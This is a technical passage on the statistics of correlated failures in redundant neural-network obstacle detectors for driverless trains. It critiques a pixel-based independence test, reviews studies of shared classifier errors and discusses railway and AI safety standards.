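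Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In terms of obstacles, each obstacle x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a channel chosen at random from all those a team might have developed would miss it. Two separately developed channels both miss that obstacle with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all obstacles, this gives

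P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The probability that both channels miss an obstacle equals p² only if every obstacle is equally difficult. If some are harder than others, both channels miss the same obstacle more often than they would if their misses were independent, even though neither channel influences the other.

For example, suppose each channel misses 42% of the hardest 5% of obstacles and 2% of the rest, so that p is still 4%. Two channels both miss 0.92% of obstacles, almost six times the 0.16% for independent channels. All six miss 0.027%, which gives a hazard rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is 67,000 times the rate for independent channels and far above the tolerable rate.

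Smaller differences in miss rate between obstacles raise the hazard rate less. In the earlier example, where a network missed 10% of obstacles at night and 1% of the others, six such channels would have a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is acceptable. Whether the system is acceptable therefore depends on how hard the hardest few per cent of obstacles are to detect, which a limit on the average miss rate does not reveal.

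Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to channels that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between them replaces the variance. If conventional image processing were good at detecting the obstacles that networks tend to miss, the covariance would be negative and the pair would fail together less often than independent channels would. This is the best argument for combining the two kinds of channel, but a distant grey object in poor light is probably hard for both to detect.

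### Testing independence through the pixels

Gleirscher and colleagues do test for independence. They accept the hardware as independent because the channels share no boards or wiring, and they expect at least one channel to notice if fog or snow has ruined the images. That leaves the possibility that the two channels evaluate images in a similar way, which they check as follows:

1. Run both channels on the same images in the same order.
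2. For each image and channel, use an explanation method by Sun and colleagues to find the pixels that were essential to the answer.
3. Record these pixels in two grids, with a 1 for each essential pixel and a 0 for every other.
4. Apply a chi-squared test, which checks whether combinations of values occur about as often as they would if the two grids were unrelated.

If the test finds a dependence, the engineers have to change the network. If it doesn't, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently and multiply their miss probabilities.

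This conclusion doesn't follow, because the essential pixels don't determine whether a channel is right. The same pixels can lead to a correct answer in daylight and a wrong one at dusk. One channel might recognise a fallen tree by its trunk and the other by its branches, and both might miss it in poor light. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that, among networks of different architectures trained on CIFAR-10, pairs with few features in common tended to share fewer errors, but some of these pairs still made similar mistakes.

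Good detectors should also fail this test. ANSI/UL 4600 requires correct answers to come from the right part of the image, so if a person is on the track, the essential pixels of both channels should fall on that person. The two grids will then overlap far more than unrelated grids would. If a pair passes, the most likely explanations are that at least one channel relies on something other than the obstacle, or that the test had too little data to detect the overlap.

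There may be too little data for a chi-squared test, which needs several expected cases in each category. Even for the small MNIST images, a grid of 28 × 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ different values. The assessor would have to group the grids into categories, but neither publication explains how.

Applying the chi-squared test to the misses would be more relevant, but a test of practical size could easily fail to detect the dependence that matters. If 1% of the misses are shared, two channels will both miss about 20 of 10,000 obstacles, compared with 16 if they are independent. The test would detect this difference only about one time in six at the usual 5% significance level. A test of two channels also covers only one of the 15 pairs among the six channels, and even if every pair were independent, all six might still fail together more often than the product of their individual miss probabilities.

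The assessor can avoid the independence assumption by running all six channels on the same obstacles and counting those that all six miss. The ordinary binomial limit then applies to the whole system. However, 370,000 obstacles without a joint miss would show only that the rate is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 99.9% confidence, which is 16 times the target of 10⁻⁷. Showing that the system meets the target would take about 5.8 million obstacles without a joint miss.

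Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make the same objection to combining separately written programs. They argue that experiments can't show independence at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. A tester with enough data to confirm independence at that level could have tested the complete system instead.

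### Measurements of shared errors

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the classic experiment on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption for the problem they had studied. Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what the experiment had involved in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

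*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same statistics to 48 versions written by AI agents. In a million tests, 27 versions never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Separate development still helps, since most versions made no errors, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the probability that they fail together.

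Vision networks share errors too. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites a comparison of ImageNet classifiers in which two networks were both right or both wrong on about 25 percentage points more images than if their errors were independent. If each network is right 75% of the time, both are wrong on about 19% of images, compared with 6% under independence.

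Five networks with different architectures can also fail on the same images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five on photographs of skin lesions and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If the same number of errors had fallen on images at random, there would have been between zero and three such images. Six dermatologists assessed 190 of those 823 images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They were right in 30% of their assessments of the difficult images and 66% of the others. This fits the Eckhardt-Lee model well, because the dermatologists hadn't learned from the same training set as the networks. Some of the difficult images were blurred, and a camera on a train can also produce blurred images.

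For obstacle detection, the most useful figure is the share of one detector's errors that all the others also make. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports a test of five detectors on 2,000 driving-simulator images. On average, the first detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections, and all five were wrong on 4.4%. All five therefore shared roughly a fifth of the first detector's errors, far more than the 0.003% allowable for the train.

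Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%. Using one network with five camera positions helped less than using five different networks, and the single network was wrong in every view on 9.7% of objects. These results support the Bremen team's preference for different recognition software over identical copies with separate cameras.

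*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also gives some support to mixed designs. On CIFAR-10, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. However, the study used deliberately unoptimised models and only 500 test images, so its results can't show whether the remaining overlap in errors is small enough for a safety case.

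Adding models often helps less than their number suggests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors were most strongly correlated within model families, but also clearly correlated between families. Together, the 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

Using a different type of sensor reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-based detector with one based on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, 2.9% of objects would be missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Beyond 50 metres, where trains most need to detect obstacles, 58%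 were missed by both, compared with 48% under independence.

None of these studies used railway obstacles, and several compared networks trained on the same data, which Gleirscher and colleagues would avoid. A good railway system might have fewer shared errors. But an overlap of one miss in 33,000 is so far below the measured values that an assessor would need more evidence than different training data and separate hardware to accept it.

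### What the standards ask for

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic railway signalling systems, accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults only. If a wire breaks in one channel, the other probably still works, but a systematic fault, such as a design error, can affect both at once. The classification errors of a trained network are also systematic, because the same image always produces the same error.

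Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and conclude that the railway standards alone aren't enough to certify the obstacle detection system. But in step 5 they apply a rule from EN 50129 that triple faults need not be detected if each module fails rarely enough. Here a triple fault means all three modules miss the same obstacle. Using the rule assumes that trained networks fail independently, like separate pieces of hardware, which is what the assessor needs to establish.

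To cover the network, they turn to two other standards. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but is inadequate for its task. An example is a network that misses a fallen tree although none of its parts is broken.

ANSI/UL 4600 requires the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Peleska and colleagues apply its section on autonomy functions in three steps. They first list the hazards that arise because no driver is aboard, including undetected obstacles, overlooked signals and moving off while passengers are boarding. They then define the operational design domain and finally evaluate every stage from the sensors to the brakes. For a neural network, the developer has to show that the false-negative and false-positive rates are acceptable, that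 the training and test data are varied enough, that the network gives correct answers for the right reasons, and that tiny changes to an image don't change the answer.

An upper confidence limit on p can serve as evidence for the first of these points. But ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical target, so the developer has to justify the tolerable hazard rate separately. The standard's examples and checklists are mainly about cars, although it is meant for any autonomous product.

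Peleska and colleagues conclude that such freight trains and driverless metros are certifiable today, but not high-speed passenger trains, because nobody has published reliable error rates for camera-based detection above 120 km/h. Their numerical case for freight trains depends on the six channels being independent. An assessor who rejected the pixel test could still accept the limit for each channel, but not the figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

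Since the Bremen team did its analysis, EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128, the railway software standard the team used. The new standard covers software development but doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a trained classifier. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the European aviation regulator EASA issued expanded guidance on machine learning the same year. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for railway equipment to railway law, so its general deadlines for high-risk systems don't directly determine when this train would have to comply.
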